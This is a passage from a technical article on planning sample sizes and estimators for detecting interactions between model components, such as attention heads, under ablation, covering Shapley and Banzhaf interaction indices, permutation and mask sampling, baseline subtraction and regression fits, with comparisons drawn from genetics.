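| 3 | 8,040 | 129,000 | 256 | 4,024 |
| 4 | 32,200 | 2,060,000 | 512 | 32,160 |

With independent runs, each additional interaction order requires 4 times as many runs if the effects stay the same size and 16 times as many if they halve. With pairing, these factors fall to 2 and 8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals (2025)* also recommends paired comparison for ordinary model evaluations because it adds power without requiring more data.

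The third column of run counts needs 32 prompts at every order. Without run noise, the number of prompts depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation across prompts to the mean:

n = 7.85 · (standard deviation / mean)²

If a three-way interaction is half as large as a pairwise one on every prompt, its standard deviation is also half as large, so detecting it takes no more prompts, only twice as many cells. In a paired design, effects that shrink with order therefore raise the required sample size much less, provided their standard deviation shrinks too. If the metric depends on sampled text, run noise adds 2^s τ² to the variance per prompt, and once this term dominates, the factors return to 4 and 16.

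Measurements of attention heads suggest that the standard deviation can be smaller for weaker interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 44 pairs of heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, and the widest 95% interval was ±0.032 logits, which implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.52 for any pair. At that standard deviation, detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes about 210 prompts, and detecting one of 0.02 takes over 5,000. But the interval for the weakest interaction, −0.004, excluded zero, so its standard deviation was no more than about 0.07.

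### When the interaction is not half the size

The sample size needed to detect an interaction depends on how ablating B changes the effect of A. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn worked this out for psychology experiments. Researchers often plan to demonstrate an effect in one study and then show in a second that a change of conditions removes it. The interaction is then as large as the original effect, but the variance of its estimate is twice as large for the same number of people per cell. For the same power, the second study therefore needs twice as many people per cell and, because it has four cells instead of two, four times as many in total. Keeping the original cell size reduces power from 80% to 51%.

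Simonsohn's example is a 1988 experiment in which people rated cartoons as funnier with a pen between their teeth than with one between their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second tested whether the effect would weaken if people picked up the pen only after seeing the cartoons. It needed at least 62 people per cell but had 21. Its interaction was not significant, and the experimenters took this as support for their theory.

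If the change of conditions removes only 70% of the effect, the second study needs four times as many people per cell and eight times as many in total. Showing that a third factor restores an effect the second factor eliminated takes 16 times the original total. Reversals need fewer people. Simonsohn estimates that some require only 30% to 50% more people per cell than the original study, though by the same algebra these would be partial reversals. A complete reversal needs half as many people per cell as the original study.

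The table applies this to ablation with independent runs. It compares an interaction with the single effect of A, which is measured in a separate two-cell experiment.

| Effect of A once B is gone | Interaction, relative to the single effect of A | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.5 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 30% as large | 0.7 | 4 times | 8 times |
| Zero | 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
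| Fully reversed | 2 | half | the same |
| Five times as large | 4 | an eighth | a quarter |

The third row describes the AND circuit, where ablating B eliminates A's effect, and a chain in which A works only through B. For these mechanisms, assuming half-size interactions overestimates the required sample size by a factor of four.

The last row describes a backup component. Suppose that A contributes 1.0 logits and that B, normally dormant, restores 0.8 of it when A fails. Ablating A lowers the output by 0.2 logits, ablating B has no effect, and ablating both lowers it by 1.0. The interaction is +0.8, four times the single effect of A, and detecting it takes a quarter as many runs as detecting that single effect. Such backup occurs in GPT-2 small, and a researcher who tests interactions only between components with large single effects will miss it.

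Effects that multiply fall between these extremes. If the metric starts at 4 and ablating either component halves it, the four cells are 4, 2, 2 and 1. The interaction is −1, and the main effect of A is 1.5, the average of 2 with B intact and 1 without it. Since the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, it needs (2 × 1.5)² = 9 times the sample. In general the factor is ((1 + b)/(1 − b))², where b is the fraction of the metric that survives ablating B. Wahlsten (1991) gave a range of 7 to 9 for multiplicative factors, which corresponds to b between about 0.45 and 0.5. The required sample grows as the effect of ablating B gets weaker, and if b is 0.8, the factor is 81.

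### Evidence from genetics

Geneticists have measured interactions of several orders for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and their data offer a rough check on whether effects shrink with order. In the largest experiment, described in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) disabled or weakened combinations of yeast genes and used colony size to measure fitness. They tested 410,399 double mutants and 195,666 triple mutants to find combinations that grew worse than expected.

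Three-gene interactions were about 25% weaker than two-gene ones. They were also rarer, with about 1% of triples interacting across the genome compared with about 3% of pairs. If interactions between network components weakened similarly, moving from pairs to triples with independent runs would multiply the required sample size by 4/0.75², or about 7, which is well below 16.

The yeast figures are imperfect evidence of typical effects. The screen counted only interactions that passed a fixed cut-off, which excluded weak interactions of either order and so brought the averages of the rest closer together. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that they missed about 40% of real three-gene interactions and that about 20% of those they reported were false. They also chose their gene pairs to cover a range of interaction strengths, not at random.

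The backup problem also occurs on a large scale in yeast. Only about 1,000 of its roughly 6,000 genes are essential on their own, but there are about 10,000 pairs of non-essential genes for which losing both is lethal. In these pairs, the interaction is far larger than either single effect.

Smaller experiments measure every combination of a few mutations, so researchers can compare interactions (which geneticists call epistasis) across all orders. Weinreich, Lan and colleagues analysed 16 such data sets, most with four to six mutations, in *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography* (2018). They expected individual terms to have less influence at higher orders. The correlation between order and influence was significant and in the expected direction in 14 data sets, or in 8 after correction for multiple tests.

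They used effect coding, which gives the coefficients of every order the same standard error. The relative sample size can therefore be calculated from the share of variance that a typical coefficient explains, which is proportional to the coefficient's square. The next table shows the results for a clear case of decline, a bacterial gene for resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim, and for one of the exceptions, a mammalian hormone receptor.

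| Order | Resistance gene: variance per term | Runs relative to order 1 | Hormone receptor: variance per term | Runs relative to order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1 | 4.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 4.3 | 10.5% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 4.3 | 0.4% | 11 |

Gelman's assumption, extended to higher orders, would put 16 in the second row and 256 in the third. Even for the resistance gene, the required sample sizes are much smaller. Converted to full differences, a typical pairwise interaction in that gene is about 25% larger than a typical main effect, so the choice of coding determines whether interactions look smaller or larger than main effects. But experimenters often choose these mutations because they are known to matter together, and randomly chosen pairs would probably interact less.

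In other analyses, higher-order interactions are not always smaller than lower-order ones. According to *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, the effects of single mutations explained the most variation in all six data sets studied, and interactions of all orders together explained between 6% and 32%. The contribution of interactions fell with order in three data sets but did not fall in another. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* rescales the data to remove interactions caused by a non-linear scale, and reports interactions of fourth order or higher in every data set, often as large as the pairwise ones.

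The choice of scale can change the sign of a three-way interaction. Kuzmin and colleagues predicted the fitness of a double mutant by multiplying the fitness of the single mutants, but measured the deviation from that prediction by subtraction. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, replaced the subtraction with a ratio. They prove that the two formulas always agree on the sign for pairs, but 12% of 7,957 reported three-way interactions changed sign. A claim that interactions shrink by a certain percentage per order therefore holds only for a particular scale, and a percentage measured from colony sizes can't simply be applied to logits.

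### Why accuracy needs more prompts

Accuracy reduces each output to right or wrong, which discards information and adds variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true/false questions, so the variance of the probabilities is 1/12. If the model always gives its most likely answer, each probability rounds to 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4.

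For interactions, the loss can be much greater. In the earlier example, the average logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, and ablating A lowers it by 0.5, ablating B by 0.7, and ablating both by 1.8. If the intact value varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, but the three reductions are the same on every prompt, then the interaction in logits is exactly +0.6 each time, and one prompt is enough to measure it.

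In accuracy, the interaction on a prompt depends on where its intact logit difference starts.

| Intact logit difference | Cells with the right answer | Interaction in accuracy | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 | 6.7% |
| 0 to 0.5 | Intact | −1 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Intact, A ablated | 0 | 1.9% |
| 0.7 to 1.8 | All but both ablated | +1 | 14.9% |
| Above 1.8 | All | 0 | 72.6% |

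The interaction in accuracy averages +0.11 with a variance of 0.176, so the formula gives 114 prompts. The interaction is zero on most prompts and negative on some of the others. If the prompts are easier, with an average intact logit difference of 6, the interaction in accuracy drops to about 0.012 and takes about 800 prompts to detect, even though the interaction in logits is the same.

Sampling the answers adds run noise. In Miller's evenly spread example, one sampled answer has an average run variance of 1/6, and a pairwise interaction sums four of these variances. With that noise alone, detecting an interaction of 0.1 in accuracy would take over 500 prompts. Averaging K answers in each cell divides the run variance by K. Miller recommends using the model's probabilities directly where possible, which removes the run noise.

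Logit difference is not always the better metric. A few prompts with extreme values can inflate its variance, while accuracy limits each prompt's interaction to between −2 and +2. If the research question is whether the model still gets the answer right, measuring the interaction in logits can't replace measuring it in accuracy, even if it takes fewer prompts.

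## Averaging over backgrounds with permutation and mask sampling

A pair of components has far too many backgrounds to run them all, so researchers have to estimate the average from a sample. Sampling adds mask variance to the prompt variance in the earlier calculations. How much it adds depends mostly on whether the estimator subtracts runs that share a background, as a paired design does with runs that share a prompt.

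### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

From here on, n is the number of components, not the number of prompts. Take a set S of s components, and let T be the set of other components that are intact, with t members. Write Δ(T) for the interaction of S in that background, which for a pair is the second difference. An interaction index is the sum of w(t) · Δ(T) over all possible backgrounds, with weights that add up to 1. The two best-known indices use these weights:

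Shapley: w(t) = 1 / [(n − s + 1) · C(n − s, t)]

Banzhaf: w(t) = 1 / 2^(n − s)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With s = 1, the formulas give the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value of a single component. The indices average the second difference, so a pair's index has the opposite sign to the interaction as defined for ablation.

To draw a background with Banzhaf weights, toss a fair coin for each of the other components to decide whether it stays intact. To draw one with Shapley weights, first choose how many of the others stay intact, with every number from 0 to n − s equally likely, and then choose which ones at random. The weights are the same if there is only one other component. With two others, C and D, they differ:

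| Intact | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C only | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| D only | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In a large model, the Shapley and Banzhaf indices weight backgrounds very differently. For a pair among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on backgrounds with 59 to 83 of the other 142 heads intact. The Shapley index gives 10% of its weight to backgrounds with at least 128 intact heads, and the Banzhaf index gives them practically none. A language model that has lost half its heads may no longer perform the task at all, in which case the Banzhaf index mostly describes a broken model. Even the Shapley index gives the fully intact background a weight of only 1/143.

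*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights with which higher-order interactions enter a lower-order index. An interaction between a set of components S and k further components is multiplied by 1/(k + 1) in the Shapley index of S and by 1/2^k in the Banzhaf index. Suppose that B backs up A only after C and D have failed, and that the interaction of A and B is then 0.8 logits. In the intact model, the pair's interaction is zero. The size of its Shapley index is 0.8/3, or 0.27, and that of its Banzhaf index is 0.8/4, or 0.20. If five other components had to fail first, the sizes would be 0.13 and 0.025. Averaging can therefore reveal such a backup, but it shrinks the measured interaction.

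### Permutation sampling

*Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Shapley index of a pair of components, A and B, equals B's Shapley value when A is always intact minus B's Shapley value when A is always ablated. Statisticians already estimated Shapley values by putting the components in random order, and the proof extends this method to pairs.

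The procedure starts with every component ablated and restores them one at a time in a random order. For four components in the order C, A, D, B, this takes five runs, with the following components intact: none, C, CA, CAD and CADB. Each pair of neighbours in the order needs one extra run that restores the second without the first.

| Neighbours | Intact background | Runs already made | Extra run |
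|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | None | none, C, CA | A |
| A and D | C | C, CA, CAD | CD |
| D and B | C and A | CA, CAD, CADB | CAB |

Suppose an ordering begins C, A, D, and v(CA) is the result of a run with only C and A restored. The second difference for A and D is then v(CAD) − v(CA) − v(CD) + v(C). Restoring the components in order already gives every term except v(CD), so each adjacent pair needs one extra run. An ordering of n components therefore takes 2n runs, n + 1 to restore everything and n − 1 extra, and yields one sample for each of its n − 1 adjacent pairs.

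The method gives the weights the Shapley index requires because, when two components are neighbours in a random ordering, the number of components before them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 2. For any given number, each set of that many other components is also equally likely. An ordering provides no samples for pairs that aren't neighbours in it. Two given components are neighbours with probability 2/n, which is 1/72 for 144 components.

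Collecting 400 samples for each of the 10,296 pairs takes 400 × 72 = 28,800 orderings of 288 runs each, or about 8.3 million runs. Sampling the pairs separately would take 10,296 × 400 × 4, or about 16.5 million. The saving comes entirely from neighbouring pairs sharing runs. The standard pseudocode, which *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) reproduces from *Faith-Shap* (2022), allots four new runs to each pair, so an implementation that makes all of them saves nothing.

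The figure of 400 is an average, and by chance most pairs will have between 360 and 440 samples. Separate sampling also takes fewer runs when a researcher needs fewer than about 5,200 of the pairs. For the 45 pairs among ten chosen heads, it takes 72,000 runs.

Higher-order interactions take many more runs to measure. Three given components are consecutive in 1 of every 3,432 orderings of 144 components, and each ordering takes 572 runs even when its triples share as many runs as possible. Getting 400 samples for every triple would take about 785 million runs.

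Gutiérrez and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance for one value function is σ²/M, where M is the number of samples for the pair and σ² is the variance of the second difference across backgrounds. With 400 samples, the standard error is σ/20. If the interaction is the same in every background, σ is zero and a single sample gives the exact answer. This holds however large the single effects are and however much other components matter, because these contributions cancel across the four runs, which differ only in the states of A and B.

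They also show how to plan the sample size when σ is unknown. A quantity confined to a fixed range has the largest variance when it takes each extreme value half of the time. For a metric between 0 and 1, the second difference lies between −2 and 2, so σ² is at most 4. A margin of ±0.1 with 95% confidence then requires at most 1,537 samples per pair. This is the worst case, and if σ is 0.5, 97 samples are enough. A second version of their method divides the samples into groups and draws more from those with higher variance.

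Running each ordering backwards as well can reduce the variance further. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), one ordering and its reverse give exact Shapley values for single components when the value function is bilinear, meaning it has no interactions above pairs. The same argument works one order higher, for interactions between pairs. Reversing the ordering keeps the pair adjacent, but the components that came before it now come after it, and vice versa. Each three-way interaction involving the pair therefore appears in exactly one of the two second differences and has weight one half in their average, as the index requires. Only interactions of order four and above still cause mask variance.

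These formulas treat the value function as fixed, so the 8.3 million runs would cover a single prompt. Repeating them on 1,000 prompts would take 8.3 billion runs. Drawing a new prompt for each ordering and using it for all 288 runs instead keeps the total at 8.3 million. The variance between samples then includes both prompt and mask variance, but each prompt's baseline still cancels within the ordering.

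### Using every run for every pair

Permutation sampling uses each run for at most a few pairs, although a run contains some information about every pair. Suppose that 70 heads are intact in a run, including A but not B. For the pair A and B, this run has A intact and B ablated, in a background of the other 69 intact heads. For any two of the ablated heads, the same run has both ablated, in a background of all 70. Every mask gives exactly one of the four combinations of intact and ablated for every pair.

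The estimator draws random masks, runs the model once on each, and updates its estimates for all 10,296 pairs after each run. Wang and Jia used this idea to value training data in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), where they called it maximum sample reuse. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues extended it to interactions of every order.

Averaging over backgrounds is simplest for the Banzhaf index, with masks drawn by tossing a fair coin for every component. The estimate for a pair is four times the average of ±v, where the sign is positive if both or neither of the two components are intact and negative if exactly one is. Since about a quarter of the masks fall into each of the four combinations, this is close to adding and subtracting the four cell averages of an ordinary factorial experiment.

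In general, the estimator draws K masks, each with a probability P(T) that the researcher has chosen. T now stands for the whole mask, including any intact members of S. Each mask contributes

X = ± v(T) · w(T) / P(T)

where w(T) is the index's weight for the background that remains after setting aside the members of S. The sign is the one that v(T) has in the second difference, or in its equivalent for higher orders. Dividing by P(T) corrects for the fact that the sampling makes some masks more likely than others. The estimate is the average of X over the K masks.

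### The variance of the reused runs

In their appendix, Thies and colleagues derive the variance of this estimator exactly. The average of X over all possible masks is the sum of P(T) · X. The probabilities cancel, which leaves the index itself, so the estimator is unbiased. The average of X² is the sum of P(T) · v(T)² · w(T)² / P(T)², in which one factor of P(T) cancels. The variance of X is the second average minus the square of the first, and averaging over K independent masks divides it by K:

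Var = (1/K) · [Σ v(T)² w(T)² / P(T) − index²]

The sum contains the squared metric rather than the squared interaction. The estimator never subtracts two runs that share a background, so nothing cancels within a sample, and the estimate for a pair with no interaction is about as noisy as the estimate for a pair with a strong one. If the metric's absolute value never exceeds V, the variance is at most F · V²/K, where the variance factor F is the sum of w(T)²/P(T) over all masks T.

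F depends on how the researcher draws the masks. Thies and colleagues mainly analyse size-uniform sampling, which makes every number of intact components from 0 to n equally likely. For single Shapley values, F is then 2(n + 1)/n times the harmonic number H(n), the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With 144 components, H(144) is 5.55 and F is 11.2. For pairs, their general sum simplifies to

F = 2(n + 1) + 4(n + 1) · H(n − 1)/(n − 1)

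which is 290 + 22.5, or about 312. A pair therefore needs about 28 times as many masks as a single component for the same bound on the standard error. The table adds triples, the Banzhaf index and a sampling scheme matched to one interaction.

| Order | Shapley, size-uniform | Banzhaf, size-uniform | Matched sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 27.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 312 | 109 | 16 |
| 3 | 11,450 | 436 | 64 |
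| Growth | log n for order 1, then n^(s−1) | 4^s √n | 4^s |

Doubling the number of components roughly doubles the variance factor for Shapley interactions between pairs and quadruples it for triples, but multiplies the Banzhaf factors by only about 1.4. Thies and colleagues use the estimator to correct the errors of a surrogate model, and recommend this correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 components.

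The Shapley factor is so large because the index gives substantial weight to masks that random sampling almost never draws. One such mask leaves only A and B intact. Its background, with everything else ablated, has a weight of 1/143, but size-uniform sampling draws the mask with a probability of about 1 in 1.5 million. When the mask does appear, the estimator therefore multiplies the model's output by 10,440. The mask that ablates only A and B has the same weight and probability, and together the two masks account for 146 of the 312.

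*SHAP-IQ* deals with the problem by running all masks of a given size, instead of sampling them, when the expected number of draws at that size exceeds the number of such masks. With 144 components, there are 20,882 masks with at most two components intact or at most two ablated. Running them all and sampling the other sizes uniformly would cut the factor for pairs from 312 to about 154. Adding all masks with exactly three components intact or exactly three ablated would take almost a million more runs.

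The alternative is to match the sampling to the interaction. For one pair, the researcher draws a background T with the index's weights, then independently includes A and B, each with probability 1/2. Each mask's probability is then w(T)/4, so X is always ±4v(T) and F is 16. In general, F is 4^s. When independent runs were divided equally among the cells, the variance of an interaction was 4^s σ²/N. The formula here is the same, with v² in place of σ².

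Matched Shapley sampling works for only one pair at a time, because the scheme for A and B is wrong for C and D. For the Banzhaf index, masks drawn by fair coin tosses match every interaction of every order at once, so one collection of masks gives F = 16 for all 10,296 pairs. The factor √n in the table comes from using size-uniform masks to estimate the Banzhaf index, which depends mostly on masks that ablate about half the components.

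The identity lets us compare this estimator with permutation sampling. With R runs in total, permutation sampling gives each pair about R/n² samples, so its variance is n²σ²/R, where σ is the standard deviation of the pair's interaction across backgrounds. Size-uniform mask sampling has a variance of about F · V²/R, where V is now a typical size of the metric. For 144 components and the Shapley index, these variances are 20,736 σ²/R and 312 V²/R, so permutation sampling is more accurate when σ is less than about an eighth of V. The better method can therefore differ between pairs in the same model. If V is 0.5 logits, permutation sampling is more accurate for pairs with σ below about 0.06 logits, which probably include many that hardly interact.

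Interactions that appear in few backgrounds are hard for any sampler to find. *Data Banzhaf* proves a lower limit on the number of runs by constructing a component that changes the output from 0 to 1 in a small share of backgrounds and does nothing in the rest. No algorithm can reliably distinguish this component from a useless one without running a background where it has an effect. Similarly, if a pair interacts in one background out of a thousand, a sampler would need about a thousand backgrounds to observe the interaction once.

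### Subtracting a baseline

The worst case in the identity is a value function that never changes. If the logit difference is 3.0 whichever components are ablated, every interaction is zero. Permutation sampling then gives exactly zero for every pair from the first sample, whereas size-uniform mask sampling with 10,000 masks still has a standard error of 0.53 for each pair.

The errors are also uneven. About 138 of the 10,000 masks will have exactly two components intact or exactly two ablated. Each adds 10,440 × 3.0/10,000, or about 3.1, to the estimate for that pair. A ranking of pairs would therefore put more than a hundred false interactions at the top, each as large as the logit difference.

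Subtracting a constant from every output before computing the estimates can greatly reduce v². This doesn't change the index, because a constant has no interactions. *SHAP-IQ* subtracts v(∅), the output with everything ablated. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that without this step the estimates would still be unbiased, but their variance would grow with the square of v(∅).

v(∅) isn't always the best choice. If a typical mask gives an output far from v(∅), subtracting it can even increase the variance. With coin-toss masks, the best constant is the average output over masks, which the researcher can estimate from a small separate sample. Suppose that the metric has an average of 3.0 over masks and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of v² is then 9.25, and the variance for a pair is about 16 × 9.25/K = 148/K. After subtracting 3.0 it is 16 × 0.25/K = 4/K, so the same precision takes 37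 times fewer masks. For 10,000 masks, the standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

Subtracting a single constant isn't enough if every mask comes with a new prompt. If the intact logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, it adds 4 to the average of v², and the variance rises from 4/K to 68/K. A paired design cancels each prompt's baseline automatically, but here the researcher has to subtract each prompt's own intact output, along with the average change that the masks cause. This takes one extra run per prompt, which can be reused for every mask tried on that prompt. Subtracting the predictions of a surrogate model fitted to the masks extends this idea.

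### Sorting masks into strata

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) also uses every run for every interaction, but sorts the runs before combining them. For each pair, it divides the masks into strata according to which of the two components are intact and how many of the others are. With 144 components, a pair has four combinations and 143 possible background sizes, or 572 strata. Each run falls into exactly one stratum per pair. The estimator averages the outputs within each stratum, then adds and subtracts these averages using the index's weights. The same averages can be used for both the Shapley and the Banzhaf index.

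Sorting removes the noise that comes from differences between strata. For example, if ablating more components steadily lowers the metric, runs with 20 and 120 intact components have very different outputs, but they are averaged separately. A constant value function gives no error if every stratum contains at least one run. With many runs in every stratum, the identity still holds approximately, with the variance within each stratum replacing v².

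But with 144 components, filling every stratum takes a very large number of runs. The stratum with both components intact and all others ablated contains a single mask, which random sampling almost never draws. The published algorithm counts an empty stratum as zero, so subtracting a baseline first is still worthwhile. For their mathematical analysis, Kolpaczki and colleagues add a warm-up phase that puts one run in every stratum they don't compute exactly. For all pairs among 144 components, the warm-up alone would take about 5.8 million runs.

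After the warm-up, the bound on the mean squared error for a pair is 2/B times the sum of the variances within the sampled strata, where B is the number of remaining runs. If all these variances are equal, the bound is 1,128 times the variance of one stratum, divided by B. This is tighter than 312 V²/B only if the variance within a stratum is less than about 28% of V².

Published comparisons favour the methods that reuse runs, but they cover input features, and only small numbers of them. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues explained a sentiment classifier on reviews of 14 words and an image classifier on pictures divided into 14 regions, with up to 16,384 runs, enough to run every mask. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley index, but the comparison counted four runs per pair for permutation sampling, without sharing runs between pairs. Sharing them would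 have allowed about twice as many orderings for the same number of runs, and so about halved the mean squared error of permutation sampling.

SHAP-IQ evaluates every subset of some sizes and samples from the rest. When Fumagalli and colleagues combined interactions of several orders into one chart, leaving out the sampled part was sometimes more accurate than using the full method, though the resulting estimate is no longer unbiased.

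*SVARM-IQ* did better still in tests on the same kinds of models. One test divided a photograph into 16 patches, which allows 65,536 masks. With 5,000 runs, SVARM-IQ's estimates were almost indistinguishable from the exact values, while those from permutation sampling were visibly wrong. But with only 16 components, a sampler draws a fair proportion of its masks from the rarest strata, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform with 144.

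### Milder masks and smaller groups

Researchers who study attention heads use far fewer masks than these calculations require. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tests claims about what individual heads do, first used 256 masks that each ablated 32 heads. A follow-up used 1,024 masks that each ablated 8 heads, to reduce the side effects of ablating so many at once. The study fitted a sparse regression to the masks instead of estimating every pair separately.

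For pairs, milder masks have a cost. In a model with 144 heads, the first design would ablate each pair together in about 12 masks and the second in only about 3. If each component stays intact with probability p, independently of the others, the variance factor for an interaction averaged over such backgrounds is

F = 1 / [p(1 − p)]^s

| Components intact | Factor for a single component | Factor for a pair |
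|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 39 |
| 90% | 11 | 123 |
| 95% | 21 | 443 |

The first row is the Banzhaf index, and the other rows are versions of it that stay closer to the intact model. Subtracting a baseline reduces the number of extra masks needed, because ablating fewer components also changes the metric less. If the heads' effects added up, the metric's standard deviation would be about 1.8 times smaller with 8 of 144 heads ablated than with 32. Because the 8-head design also has four times as many masks, this would roughly cancel its loss of precision. Even so, the standard error for a pair would be about 0.36 of the metric's standard deviation across masks in the 32-head design and 0.60 of the smaller standard deviation in the 8-head design. For 80% power, an interaction would have to be about as large as the design's own standard deviation with 32 heads ablated and 1.7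 times as large with 8.

The same study also ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of its five most selective heads, leaving the rest of the model intact. Together with the intact run, this gives every interaction among the five heads with no variance from sampling masks. It also gives exact Shapley and Banzhaf indices within the group, because each pair has only eight backgrounds, the subsets of the other three heads. The number of runs doubles with each added head, so the follow-up's 1,024 masks could have covered every subset of ten heads on one prompt. The results apply only while the heads outside the group are intact, and a backup component outside the group can still hide an effect inside it.

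## Fitting interactions by regression on random masks

Regression estimates all single effects and interactions together from one collection of masks. Each estimate excludes what the other fitted terms explain, so its error depends only on the part of the output that the full fit doesn't explain. Without a fit, the error of an estimate that reuses every run depends on the whole output, which can be much larger. However, ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as terms, and it can't separate terms that always vary together in the sampled masks.

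### From masks to columns

The researcher draws random masks, runs the model on each, and enters the results in a table with one row per mask. Every component has a column, which is 1 if the component is intact and 0 if it is ablated. Every pair has a column too, the product of its two components' columns, which is 1 only if both are intact. The regression then looks for coefficients that make this formula match the outputs:

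v ≈ c + Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j

Here x_i is the column of component i, and c is the predicted output with everything ablated. Weighted least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum, over all masks, of the squared gap between output and prediction. To include triples, the researcher adds products of three columns.

With only two components, the example from the beginning gives this table:

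| Mask | x_A | x_B | x_A x_B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Only A intact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Only B intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Four rows determine four coefficients exactly, giving c = 1.2, β_A = 1.1, β_B = 1.3 and β_AB = −0.6. The product coefficient β_AB is the second difference, so it has the opposite sign to the ablation interaction of +0.6.

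The number of columns, not counting the constant, grows quickly with the number of components.

| Components | Columns up to pairs | Columns up to triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 175 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,525 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 43,744 |
| 144 | 10,440 | 497,784 |
| 1,152 | 664,128 | about 255 million |

With fewer runs than columns, least squares has no unique solution. Computing time is also a constraint, because it grows with the number of runs times the square of the number of columns, plus the cube of the number of columns. For all triples among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the square matrix in the least-squares equations would take up about 2 terabytes.

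### What the coefficients estimate

If the fit included a column for every possible combination of components, it would reproduce every output, so the weights would make no difference. With fewer columns, the weights determine which masks the fit matches most closely, and therefore which average over backgrounds each coefficient estimates.

KernelSHAP, a widely used method for explaining a prediction by its input features, fits a regression with columns for single components only. A mask with t of n components intact gets the weight 1/C(n − 2, t − 1), and the fit must be exact when all components are intact and when all are ablated. With these weights and constraints, the coefficients are the Shapley values. Masks with very few or very many intact components get the most weight. For 144 heads, the masks with one intact head have 36 times the total weight of the masks with 72.

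*Faith-Shap* keeps these weights and conditions and adds the product columns. In a fit up to pairs, each pair's coefficient is a weighted average of its second difference across backgrounds. The backgrounds with t intact components have a total weight proportional to (t + 1)(n − 1 − t), which is largest when about half the components are intact. For a pair among 144 heads, the fully intact background has a weight of 1/3,480, compared with 1/143 in the Shapley index. If all masks have equal weight instead, the pair's coefficient is exactly its Banzhaf index.

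*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) estimates the Shapley interaction index by regression, one order at a time. It first estimates the Shapley values of single components and subtracts the resulting predictions from the outputs. It then fits the pair interactions to the residuals, using a regression column for each pair whose value is −½ if exactly one member is intact and 0 otherwise.

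The example shows where the −½ comes from. The Shapley values are 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, which add up to the gain of 1.8 over the fully ablated model when both are intact. With only A intact, the predicted gain is A's Shapley value of 0.8, but the real gain is 1.1. Shapley values divide the second difference of −0.6 equally between A and B, so A's value includes −0.3 from an interaction that doesn't occur while B is ablated. Multiplying −0.6 by −½ gives the missing 0.3.

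Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the Shapley index for pairs. They conjecture the same for higher orders, and the conjecture held in numerical checks. They also warn that errors in the estimates at one order carry over to the next. A simpler version of KernelSHAP-IQ fits all orders at once. It was often accurate with few runs, but its interaction estimates don't converge to the Shapley index as the runs increase.

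Fitting interactions can also improve estimates for single components. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) fits a polynomial and then divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its components to get Shapley values. PolySHAP is KernelSHAP when the polynomial has no product terms, and Faith-Shap when it has all products up to some order. If the researcher includes only some of the products, a pair's coefficient depends on which other products are in the fit and no longer estimates a fixed index.

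The next table adds Faith-Shap to the earlier comparison of the Shapley and Banzhaf indices, for a backup component whose 0.8-logit interaction appears only after other components have failed. It shows the size of the coefficient each method approaches as the number of masks grows.

| Method | Index for pairs | Two others must fail first | Five others must fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Shapley | 0.27 | 0.13 |
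| Faith-Shap up to pairs | Faith-Shap | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| Equal weights | Banzhaf | 0.20 | 0.025 |

### The error is the structure left out of the fit

When the prompts and replacement activations are fixed and the metric is computed from logits, a language model gives the same output every time it is run with the same mask. Any gap between the output and the regression's prediction must therefore come from interactions that have no column in the design matrix, rather than from the random noise that textbook regression assumes.

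Suppose that a circuit of three heads contributes 0.8 logits if all three are intact and nothing otherwise. A fit up to pairs, with equal weights on all eight masks, gives these predictions:

| Heads intact | Output | Prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

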